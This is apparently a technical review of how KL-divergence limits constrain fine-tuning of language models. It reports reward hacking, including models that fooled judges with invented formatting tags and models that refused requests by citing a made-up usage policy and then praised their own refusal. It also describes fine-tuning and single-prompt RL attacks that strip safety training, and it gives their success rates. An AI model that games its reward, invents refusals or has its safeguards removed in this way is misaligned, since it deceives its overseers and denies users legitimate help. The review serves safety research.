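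Lyu and colleagues argue that depth is the wrong focus, because an answer can turn harmful at any point and the model then tends to continue in the same direction. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that a small change in output probabilities does not imply that a model has stopped recognizing harm. In chat models from several families, including Llama, Gemma and gpt-oss, the researchers could detect harmful content from internal activations, and detection improved as the answer got longer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, fairly describes the evidence as consistent with the shallow-alignment hypothesis in selected models and settings.

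### Reinforcement learning changes few positions

RL for reasoning also changes only a small share of tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RL with verifiable rewards. One used DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty, and the other used SimpleRL, a more constrained GRPO recipe. On the trained models' answers to AIME 2024 math competition problems, more than 83% of token positions had almost no divergence from the base model under DAPO, and more than 98% under SimpleRL. The average divergence was highest near the start of an answer, fell through the middle and rose slightly toward the end.

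Meng and colleagues tested whether the changed positions matter by letting one model write an answer and taking the next token from the other model wherever the two diverged by more than a threshold. The table gives the number of tokens per answer that this changed.

| RL recipe | Model writing the answer | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base | 38 (3.9%) | from 8% to over 25% |
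| SimpleRL | RL-trained | 29 (5%) | from 26% to about 8% |
| DAPO | Base | 280 (7.8%) | from 8% to over 44% |
| DAPO | RL-trained | 173 (10.1%) | from 45% to about 8% |

A few percent of the tokens therefore account for nearly all of the gain in accuracy. Not all fine-tuning makes such sparse changes. When the researchers trained the same base model on 42,000 example answers, many more positions changed, and the divergence was higher throughout the answer.

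Most of the tokens RL promoted were already plausible under the base model. At positions with substantial divergence, the RL-trained model's top choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top choices at those positions had a base probability below 1%.

Modest changes like these can still multiply into a large amplification. Suppose an answer depends on ten token choices, each with probability one quarter, so the reference model makes all ten about once in a million times. Making each choice certain raises any token's probability by at most a factor of four, but it makes the answer about a million times as probable, with a divergence of 13.9 nats. If the answer is 1,000 tokens long, 99% of positions are unchanged.

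The study's measure is also poorly suited to detecting rare behaviors. Meng and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed 0.69 at any position, and they mostly applied it to only the most probable tokens, up to 70% of the total probability. A token whose probability rises from one in a million to 1% will usually fall outside that 70%. They found similar sparsity with the full distribution, but even then this rise adds only 0.0035, and they class a token as low-divergence if its value is below 0.01. KL(fine-tuned || reference) for the same change would be 0.082 nats.

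### Errors in the logged divergence

The divergence that developers see during training is usually the sampled average of log ratios described earlier, the method also used in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). This estimator, known as K1, is correct on average, but it can be negative on a given batch even though the true divergence is never negative.

Many training libraries use an alternative called K3. It computes r − 1 − ln r, where r is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the fine-tuned model's. The result is never negative and should be correct on average, but only on tokens that the fine-tuned model sampled. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, on tokens from any other source it estimates neither direction of the KL divergence.

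K3 can also be very noisy. Amini and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews and estimated its divergence from the original with 4,000 samples for each of 512 prompts. K1 gave an average of 6.76 nats, and K3, applied to whole outputs, gave 6.28. For estimates that used one sample per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 with K1 and 2.54 with K3. The noise came from occasional negative reviews, which were rare after fine-tuning but still likely under the original model, so r was very large. Amini and colleagues attribute K3's lower average to numerical instability.

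Amplified behaviors cause the opposite problem, because they can be missing from the sample. Suppose training has raised a behavior from one in a million to 1.2% and changed nothing else, for a true divergence of 0.1 nats. A batch of 64 answers contains no instance of the behavior 46% of the time. In those batches, the K1 estimate is −0.012 nats and the K3 estimate is 0.00007 nats, so the model appears to have barely changed.

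A larger sample helps only with behaviors that have become fairly common. Raising a behavior from one in a billion to one in 10,000 uses about 0.001 nats, and a sample of 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of containing no instance of it. Ordinary changes in style would also hide the behavior's contribution to the average. If they give the log ratios of whole answers a standard deviation of 1.4 nats, the average over 1,000 answers has a standard error of 0.04 nats, about forty times that contribution. A logged value accurate to within a few hundredths of a nat can therefore be too imprecise for detecting a 100,000-fold amplification.

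Amini and colleagues' estimator reduces the error by computing the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position of the sampled answers. In their test, this cut the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11. *EMA Policy Gradient* proposes a version that takes less compute because it is exact only for the most probable tokens and samples the rest. If a behavior depends on the first token, the exact calculation detects the change even when no sampled answer contains the behavior. It still misses changes that appear only after a rare beginning that no sampled answer has.

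The penalty can also differ from the one the developer intended. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes the common practice of taking the gradient of each token's estimate separately. Shah and colleagues found that adding K1 to the training loss this way gives a penalty whose average gradient is zero. In their mathematics runs with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training became unstable with K1 in the loss, while subtracting K1 from the reward gave the correct gradient and stable training. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports a more extreme failure with K1 in a diffusion language model, where the estimated divergence fell far below zero while the model drifted without constraint.

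GRPO adds K3 to the loss, which was stable in Shah and colleagues' runs. But as the diffusion paper points out, K3's average gradient is then that of KL(reference || fine-tuned), which restrains rare events less than KL(fine-tuned || reference) does. For a behavior that depends on a single token, this raises the optimum calculated earlier for β = 0.1 from 2.2% to 90%.

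## What an optimizer does with the budget when the reward is flawed

Reinforcement learning moves the probability of a rare behavior toward the maximum the divergence budget allows when the reward mistakenly gives that behavior a high score. The score needed depends on what else the model could produce with the same divergence.

### How large the mistake has to be

Suppose that the reference model's ordinary answers have accurate scores that follow a bell curve. A harmful behavior with a starting probability of one in a million gets a mistaken score of r standard deviations above the average. At the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, the odds of the behavior grow by a factor of

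exp(r/β) / exp(1/(2β²))

with β measured in standard deviations of reward per nat. The denominator is there because a lower β also favors the best ordinary answers.

If r is 10, the behavior's final probability is 1.3% at β = 1 and 98.5% at β = 0.5. If r is 4, the probability peaks at 0.3% when β = 0.25, and at lower values of β higher-scoring ordinary answers displace the behavior. The behavior can make up half of all outputs at some β only if its score is at least 5.3 standard deviations above the average. About one ordinary answer in a million scores more than 4.75 standard deviations above the average, so the behavior has to score somewhat higher than ordinary answers that are equally rare.

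A flaw matters more with real scores because ordinary answers eventually stop improving. If the best ordinary answers score 3 and answers that exploit the flaw score 4, a model optimized with a low enough β mostly gives the exploiting answers. In RL with verifiable rewards, every accepted answer scores 1, so a correct answer can't outscore a wrong one that a faulty checker accepts.

### Rewards with heavy tails

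Kwa and colleagues studied reward errors with no practical upper limit. They call a distribution of rewards heavy-tailed if the fraction of outputs with reward above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. They prove that if the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target average reward and any KL budget above zero, some other model exceeds the target while staying within the budget.

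The proof takes all outputs scoring above a threshold t, multiplies their probabilities by the same factor so that they total c/t, and scales down the rest. These outputs score at least t, so they contribute at least c to the average reward. For example, let the fraction of outputs scoring above t be 1/t³, which gives the reference model an average reward of 1.5, and let c be 10.

| Threshold t | Starting probability of scoring above t | Final probability | Average reward | KL divergence |
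|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 nats |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | 16.5 | 0.0024 nats |
| 10 million | 10⁻²¹ | 0.0001% | 16.5 | 0.000034 nats |

The average reward stays at 16.5 while the divergence falls toward zero. Kwa and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a slightly larger final probability, 1/t^0.8, so the average reward grows while the divergence falls. With t at ten billion, the average reward would be about 150 and the divergence 0.0000005 nats.

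By the two-outcome bound, a budget of B nats lets outputs with score t and starting probability q add roughly tB/ln(1/q) to the average score. If the scores have a heavy tail, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the gain grows without limit as t increases. If q falls exponentially with t, ln(1/q) grows in proportion to t, so the gain levels off.

In the last row of the table, 999,999 outputs in a million come from the same distribution as before, apart from a tiny rescaling. If the extreme scores are errors, the model earns a huge reward while staying about as useful as it was at the start. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

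The theorem proves that such models exist, but training may not produce them. Kwa and colleagues describe them as one family of high-scoring models among others, and think reward and divergence will more likely grow together under a fixed penalty. They worry more about a hard cap on divergence. In their toy model, training can adjust the quality of ordinary answers and the frequency and severity of exploits. Once the average reward is large, making exploits more severe and ordinary answers worse raises it further without adding divergence.

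### Light tails, and the reward models tested

The result reverses if rewards are light-tailed. A bounded KL divergence then limits the average reward, which approaches the reference model's average as the divergence goes to zero. If rewards are normally distributed, a budget of B nats raises the average by at most √(2B) standard deviations, which is 0.45 at 0.1 nats and 0.045 at 0.001 nats.

Kwa and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result for a reward that is the sum of true quality and an error independent of it. If both are light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, lowering β makes the optimal model's true quality grow without limit.

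They acknowledge that the independence assumption is the weak point. In their example, the errors average zero at every level of quality but are large only for mediocre answers, those within one standard deviation of the average. Selecting for very high scores then selects mediocre answers with large positive errors. They say the true quality of these answers approaches zero in the limit. The limit should be one standard deviation above average, because selection also favors the top of the mediocre range, but quality stops improving in either case.

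To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B Chat. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

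Their automated search for high-scoring text, which produced the 13.35-nat example above, found only modest rewards at extremely low probabilities. Together these results suggest light tails, but samples of this size provide little information about outputs rarer than one in 30,000, and no search can cover all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Light-tailed rewards also do not guarantee light-tailed errors, although Kwa and colleagues consider the exceptions unusual.

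Rewards from other sources could be heavy-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues give the profits of a stock-trading agent as an example. Limiting the agent's reward to a fixed range would rule out catastrophic Goodhart, but the agent would then be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one. The Rényi penalties that Zhang and colleagues tested are another remedy, and they leave the reward unchanged.

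Catastrophic Goodhart therefore applies more to rewards that could be used than to those used in most current training. A bounded reward cannot cause it, but at a low β it can still make a one-in-a-million behavior nearly certain.

### Closeness to an imitator

A fine-tuned model can stay close to an imitator and still be far from the people imitated, as the earlier example from Cohen and colleagues showed. This can happen because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour.

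Suppose people behave a certain way in one conversation in a billion, and a model trained to imitate them does so in one in a thousand. The divergence between them, in the direction that imitation training minimizes, is only 0.001 nats. If fine-tuning then raises the rate to 10%, the fine-tuned model is 0.37 nats from the imitator but 1.75 nats from the people. A budget of 0.4 nats would therefore permit this change if measured from the imitator, but not if measured from the people.

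An imitator will often overestimate the probability of behaviors that people never show, because a finite record of their conduct cannot rule them all out. Cohen and colleagues argue that this matters most for simple behaviors in new situations. For example, "say nothing from now on" is a short rule, and a careful predictor has little basis for excluding it in situations the record doesn't cover.

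Their theorem makes this precise for an idealized imitator, Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable way of predicting the next action or observation, gives each a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its program length in bits, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. The imitator has observed trusted people acting for a while, and an agent then chooses actions to maximize some utility function. Under the theorem, once an event occurs that has never occurred before, some policy achieves nearly the highest possible utility while staying within a fixed KL divergence of the imitator for the rest of the agent's life. The limit depends on a constant and on the number of bits needed to describe the utility function, the event and a number related to the target utility.

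The proof pairs each predictor with a variant that makes the same predictions until the new event and then switches to the high-utility policy. If the switching instructions take 100 extra bits, each variant starts with at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of its original. Earlier data can't change this ratio because the two predict identically until the event. When the event occurs, the imitator therefore still assigns the switch a probability of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and following the new policy from then on adds at most about 100 bits (69 nats) of divergence.

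That one-time divergence is large compared with the budgets discussed so far, but it does not grow with the length of the agent's life. An allowance of 0.02 nats per token reaches it after about 3,500 tokens. More training data helps very little. It makes the simplest unprecedented event harder to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

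The theorem assumes Solomonoff induction, which nobody can compute and which a neural network only loosely resembles. It shows that a policy exists without showing that training would find it. The phrase "nearly the highest possible utility" refers to the world as the imitator predicts it. The conclusion is alarming only if near-maximal reward requires harmful actions, such as taking control of the reward itself, which Cohen and colleagues consider plausible for very capable agents.

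### The teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a base model without safety training. One copy played a student, and a fine-tuned agent played the teacher. A sentiment classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1, and the teacher's reward was the sum of these scores over a 256-token conversation. A hard cap built into the agent's network limited its total divergence from the reference, the unmodified Mixtral model, to 10 nats per conversation in some runs and 20 in others.

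The 20-nat teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Empty turns are short, so more of them fit into the conversation, and the teacher switched from double to single spacing to fit in still more. The 10-nat teacher had moderate success with the same behavior, but its budget was too small to make silence reliable or to change the spacing.

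Most of the divergence occurred in the first few replies. Once a transcript contains several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicts more of them, so continuing the pattern adds little divergence. The early divergence is the one-time amount from the proof, and it is smaller here than in the 100-bit example. A budget of 10 nats can make any behavior certain if its starting probability is at least one in 22,000. With 20 nats, the threshold falls to one in 485 million.

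The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo compare pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first model won.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat teacher against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat teacher against 10-nat teacher | 17.7% | 14.3% |

When conversations were longer but the total budget stayed the same, leaving less divergence per token, empty replies remained about as frequent at 10 nats and became more frequent at 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should think about total divergence instead of divergence per token.

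They also doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. They did not measure that frequency, but if they are right, the 10-nat teacher is more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the training data. That would be an example of the divergence not obeying the triangle inequality.

Silence toward a student is bad teaching, but it isn't dangerous. The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can switch a language model to a simple, unusual behavior with a modest, one-time increase in divergence. It does not test whether near-optimal behaviors tend to be simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward.

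### An imitator that asks for help

The cautious reference from Cohen and colleagues, described earlier, addresses the missing triangle inequality. If three plausible models of the trusted people assign probabilities of 20%, 5% and 0% to an action, the reference assigns it 0%, so no policy with a finite divergence from the reference can take that action.

These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. It would be useless if it asked constantly, but an earlier theorem by Cohen and other collaborators shows that the cube of the probability of asking, summed over all time, is finite. The agent can therefore have more than a 1% chance of asking at only a finite number of steps, although that number may be large.

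Even in theory, the remedy has a drawback, since staying close to what people might do excludes strategies that no person would think of, including good ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate the plausible set, but they hesitate to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble could omit the model that matters.

### What the overoptimization curves measured

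Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) provide the classic evidence on flawed rewards in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of human judges, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preference labels. When they optimized language models against the proxies, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

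With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n sampling: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. The gold score returns to its starting level at four times the divergence where it peaks under the first formula, and at about 7.4 times under the second. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to a divergence of about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to 10 nats.

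These curves are the main empirical argument for a divergence limit, since stopping near the peak avoids the decline. But at a given divergence, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score and left the gold score about the same, so Gao and colleagues compare the penalty's effect to early stopping. They caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The RL formula fitted these methods' win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length, a feature the methods often exploit, did not remove the decline.

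In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study how large the budget should be. They model the task as using pairwise comparisons to choose among responses whose quality is normally distributed. They prove that the gain in true reward grows at most as the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, whichever is smaller. A budget larger than that logarithm risks overoptimization. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 therefore adds only about 6.2 nats to the useful budget.

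Tests of the formula used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gold score. For the smallest proxy, a formula with the plain logarithm instead of its square root fitted about as well, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. The tests involved selecting and reweighting sampled answers, not training a language model with RL.

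A budget that is right for average quality can be far too large for rare harms. If 100,000 comparisons are relevant to a prompt, Aouad and colleagues would set the budget at around ln(100,000), or 11.5 nats. That is exactly enough divergence to make a one-in-100,000 behavior certain, and enough to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million behavior to 86%. Gao and colleagues also note that very small, targeted changes could substantially alter a model's behavior within a small KL budget, which is one reason they advise against using KL to compare different optimization methods.

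### Why a limit favors unsurprising behavior

There is a good argument that KL limits still make strange solutions less likely. Under the exp(reward/β) rule described earlier, the more common of two equally rewarded answers stays more common. An answer that starts out a million times rarer than another needs 13.8β more reward to become equally probable. If rewards run from 0 to 1, this is impossible at β = 0.1, where the required difference is 1.38, but possible at β = 0.04, where it is 0.55.

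The penalty applies to surprising text, but harmful plans can consist of unsurprising sentences, which weakens this argument. Individually plausible steps can lead to an outcome that the reference model almost never produces, as in the earlier example of ten token choices. A penalty weak enough to permit useful learning over thousands of tokens may also permit such an outcome.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested how closely real training follows the rule about equal rewards. In theory, if a checker accepts both a correct answer and a wrong one, KL-regularized training leaves their relative odds unchanged at any β. The researchers trained a small transformer on 64 multiplication problems with 100 possible answers, so they could compute every probability exactly. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer, and the researchers varied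 how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted answers, averaged over problems. After training without a KL penalty, the share fell to 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64 problems, the share averaged 16.0%, but the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56% and their median was below the starting level. At three times the learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

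The difference arises because all the problems share the same parameters. Training on a problem that accepts a wrong answer raises that answer's probability on all the problems, and training on one that rejects it lowers that probability. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own parameters, the number of problems sharing the wrong answer no longer mattered. For rare harmful behaviors, this implies that an error repeated across many prompts is more dangerous than the same number of scattered errors, though the wrong answers in this experiment were not rare initially.

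### Reward hacking with and without a KL penalty

Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared training with and without a KL penalty on grade-school mathematics problems. Some runs used a fixed rule to check the answers, and others used a small language model, which was easier to fool. The table gives true accuracy on test problems.

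| Model and source of reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, rule | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, rule | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, model as judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, model as judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty prevented a collapse in the last row, where accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without it. In the runs with a judge, models trained without the penalty learned to fool the judge with excess brackets and invented formatting tags. When the reward was a reliable rule, the penalty gave no benefit and lowered the smaller model's accuracy by eight points.

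Gradient regularization did better than the KL penalty in all four cases, even though it doesn't limit divergence from the reference model. It penalizes large gradients, which steers training toward solutions whose reward changes little when the parameters change slightly. The researchers argue that exploits tend to be sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change to an answer greatly changes its score. They acknowledge that the method could fail when a flaw is broad and flat.

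Another approach is to correct the direction of each update. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) assumes that much reward hacking happens when the reward model ranks a bad response above the average of its group, so training makes that response more probable. A KL penalty limits how far such an update can go, but the update still goes in the wrong direction. The paper's method gives less weight to responses whose ranking would flip after a small change to the reward model. It had the highest win rate in most of the paper's tests on summarization and instruction following.

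In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that a KL penalty did not improve their results, so they trained without one. When the judge scored answers without reasoning first, the trained models' scores rose while a stronger judge's ratings fell. When the judge reasoned before scoring, the stronger judge's ratings were high too, but the models earned them by refusing the request, citing an invented usage policy that forbade it, and adding a favorable assessment of their own refusal. A Llama 3.1 8B model trained this way won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public benchmark. Liu and colleagues had already instructed the judge to guard against manipulative answers.

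The penalty can also work against attempts to make bad outputs rarer. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that near the optimum of a KL-penalized objective, further lowering the probability of bad outputs reduces the average return. If bad outputs have probability p at the optimum, eliminating them lowers the objective by −β ln(1 − p), by the formula for removing a behavior. With β = 0.1, the loss is a ten-millionth of a reward point if p is one in a million, but about 0.07 points if a flawed reward has already raised p to one half.

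## What fine-tuning on few examples does to safety training

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples can make a safety-trained model comply with most harmful requests, and so can fine-tuning on some sets of a thousand harmless examples. Most of the experiments behind these findings did not limit divergence from the original model, so they don't show that a divergence of a few nats is enough to have this effect.

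### The first results

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service and Llama-2-7B-Chat on their own machines. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers rated 5, before and after fine-tuning.

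| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 1.8% → 87.0% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset had its own system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request), which the researchers also used in testing. Training Llama on the ten examples took only five gradient steps. Adding 100 safety examples to the 100 harmful ones lowered GPT-3.5's final rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above its starting rate.

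The effect of fine-tuning on benign data varies a lot between models. In the later study that measured divergence token by token, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models on a dialogue summarization dataset. The rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 23.4% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, but only from 1.8% to 2.0% for Gemma-1.1-7B-IT.

### Newer models and defenses

Researchers have since proposed dozens of defenses, many meant to make safety training survive later fine-tuning. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had such defenses. They applied nine kinds of tampering, two of which used only benign data. For each combination of model and tampering method, an automated search tried 40 configurations and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and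 reasoning, by more than 10%.

The limit on lost ability matters because a badly damaged model can look dangerous without being much use to anyone. When the search ignored ability, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 59% to 18%.

StrongREJECT scores the harmfulness of an answer from 0 to 1, based on whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it, and undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The most effective kind of attack averaged 0.84 across models, only slightly more than the 0.82 average for plain fine-tuning on harmful examples.

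The defenses mostly failed. CRL lowered the worst score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.87. TAR lowered it by 0.12, but the defended model scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the original. Defenses did better against a much weaker attack with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. In that test, a tuned version of the Booster defense cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07.

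Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test with 64 harmful examples, where Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that includes its own experiments, also found that an attack's effect depends heavily on the model and does not rise or fall steadily with model size.

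### Which benign data do the damage

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, ranked the examples in Alpaca and Dolly by how far each was expected to push a model's internal activations toward compliance. They trained three models on the 1,000 riskiest examples, the 1,000 safest or 1,000 random ones. The table shows the share of harmful answers on DirectHarm4, a set of direct harmful requests.

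| Model and dataset | Before training | Random 1,000 | Riskiest 1,000 | Safest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.8% | 36.8% | 63.8% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.8% | 37.0% | 91.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.0% | 26.3% | 47.0% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.0% | 21.5% | 84.8% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 26.3% | 45.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Dolly | 9.5% | 26.8% | 83.5% | 10.2% |

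In five of the six cases, fine-tuning on the safest examples left the model safer than it was before training. These examples were mostly classification tasks and questions about a supplied text, while the riskiest were more often open-ended questions with long answers. The label "benign" is loose, since one of the high-risk Dolly examples printed in the paper explains how to fake a fever to get out of school.

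Removing the riskiest fifth of a 10,000-example sample helped, but not always enough. With Dolly, Llama 3's harmful rate fell from 79% to 60%, which was still nearly five times the original rate.

Safety-trained models tend to refuse some benign requests. Training a model to answer them replaces refusals with answers, as harmful fine-tuning does. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines when this training also leads the model to answer harmful requests.

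They found that two conditions were both necessary. The model had to refuse many of the training requests at first, and those requests had to lack a narrow surface feature that would let it learn to answer only them. In one comparison, Llama-3.1-8B initially refused 91% of one training set and 94% of another. It did not refuse 69% of harmful test requests after training on the first set, compared with 5% after training on the second, which had such a feature. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gap is large.

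The main test used sets of 1,000 benign examples that met both conditions. A model judge scored answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help).

| Model | Ordinary benign data | Benign data the model tended to refuse | Harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

An answer can contain no refusal and still give no real help. In one series of runs, 94% of the answers contained no refusal phrase, yet the average score was only 2.47. Counting missing refusals can therefore make a model look more dangerous than judging the content of its answers would.

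### Reinforcement learning on one prompt

Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with a single prompt to remove language models' safety training, and the models largely kept their abilities. Microsoft (2026) reports that the method worked on 15 models, including gpt-oss-20b and versions of Gemma and DeepSeek-R1. TechInformed reports that the models had 7 to 20 billion parameters and that the effect spread to many kinds of harm the prompt did not involve.

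GRPO trains the model on many of its own responses to each prompt, so even a single prompt provides many training examples. Many GRPO recipes drop the KL penalty, so we can't tell from the use of GRPO alone whether training limited divergence.

In *Token Buncher* (2025), fewer than 100 steps of harmful RL bypassed most of the models' safety training, despite a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. A penalty that small barely constrains the model. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the penalty covers the whole output, it allows a divergence of up to 1,000 nats, and making a one-in-a-million behavior certain would incur a penalty of only 0.014 reward points.

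*Bait* (2026) cites several concurrent studies that found harmful RL more destructive than harmful supervised training, because it breaks safety training while preserving the model's abilities. Hossain and colleagues' benchmark does not test this claim, since none of its nine attacks uses RL.

### Examples, weight changes and nats

Fine-tuning on few examples can change the weights a lot, and even a small change in the weights can cause a large divergence in outputs.

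The number of examples is a poor predictor even of the harm. Wang and colleagues made four training sets from the same 100 benign examples, with the same answers, and varied how often the model initially refused the requests. As the refusal rate rose from 6% to 18%, 49% and 88%, the harm score after training rose from 1.07 to 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, increasing the number of random Alpaca examples from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered Llama 3's harmful rate from 37% to 24% but raised Llama 3.1's from 26% to 62%.

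The size of the weight change is also a poor guide to how much a model's outputs change on other inputs. Consider a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the input's components, trained on one example until its output for that example has risen by 1. Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction of the example's input. If a second input has the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the first, its output rises by 0.3. If both inputs were twice as long, the weights would move half as far, but the outputs would change by the same amounts. *Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues) proves a more general version of this result and concludes that keeping weight changes small cannot by itself prevent changes on other inputs.

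Restricting which weights can change doesn't help much either. Hossain and colleagues also tested LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. After harmful training, models averaged 0.81 on StrongREJECT with LoRA and 0.82 when all the weights could change.

Two of these studies, the per-token study by Qi and colleagues described earlier and one by Zhang and colleagues, measured the divergence that a small training set produced. Zhang and colleagues trained on high-risk or low-risk benign examples, then measured divergence token by token on harmful requests. The safest examples caused very little divergence, while the riskiest caused a lot, again mostly in the first few tokens.

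Both papers plot their results by token position and give no total for the whole answer. The two-outcome bound gives the smallest total consistent with the harmful rates used here, which were all measured on HEx-PHI, the benchmark from the 2023 study.

| Model and training data | Harmful answers | Smallest average divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, random 1,000 from Dolly | 5.9% → 9.7% | 0.011 nats |
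| Llama 3 8B, safest 1,000 from Dolly | 5.9% → 1.4% | 0.026 nats |
| Llama 3 8B, riskiest 1,000 from Alpaca | 5.9% → 39.7% | 0.49 nats |
| Llama 3 8B, riskiest 1,000 from Dolly | 5.9% → 91.0% | 2.3 nats |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 100 harmful examples | 1.5% → 87.9% | 3.3 nats |

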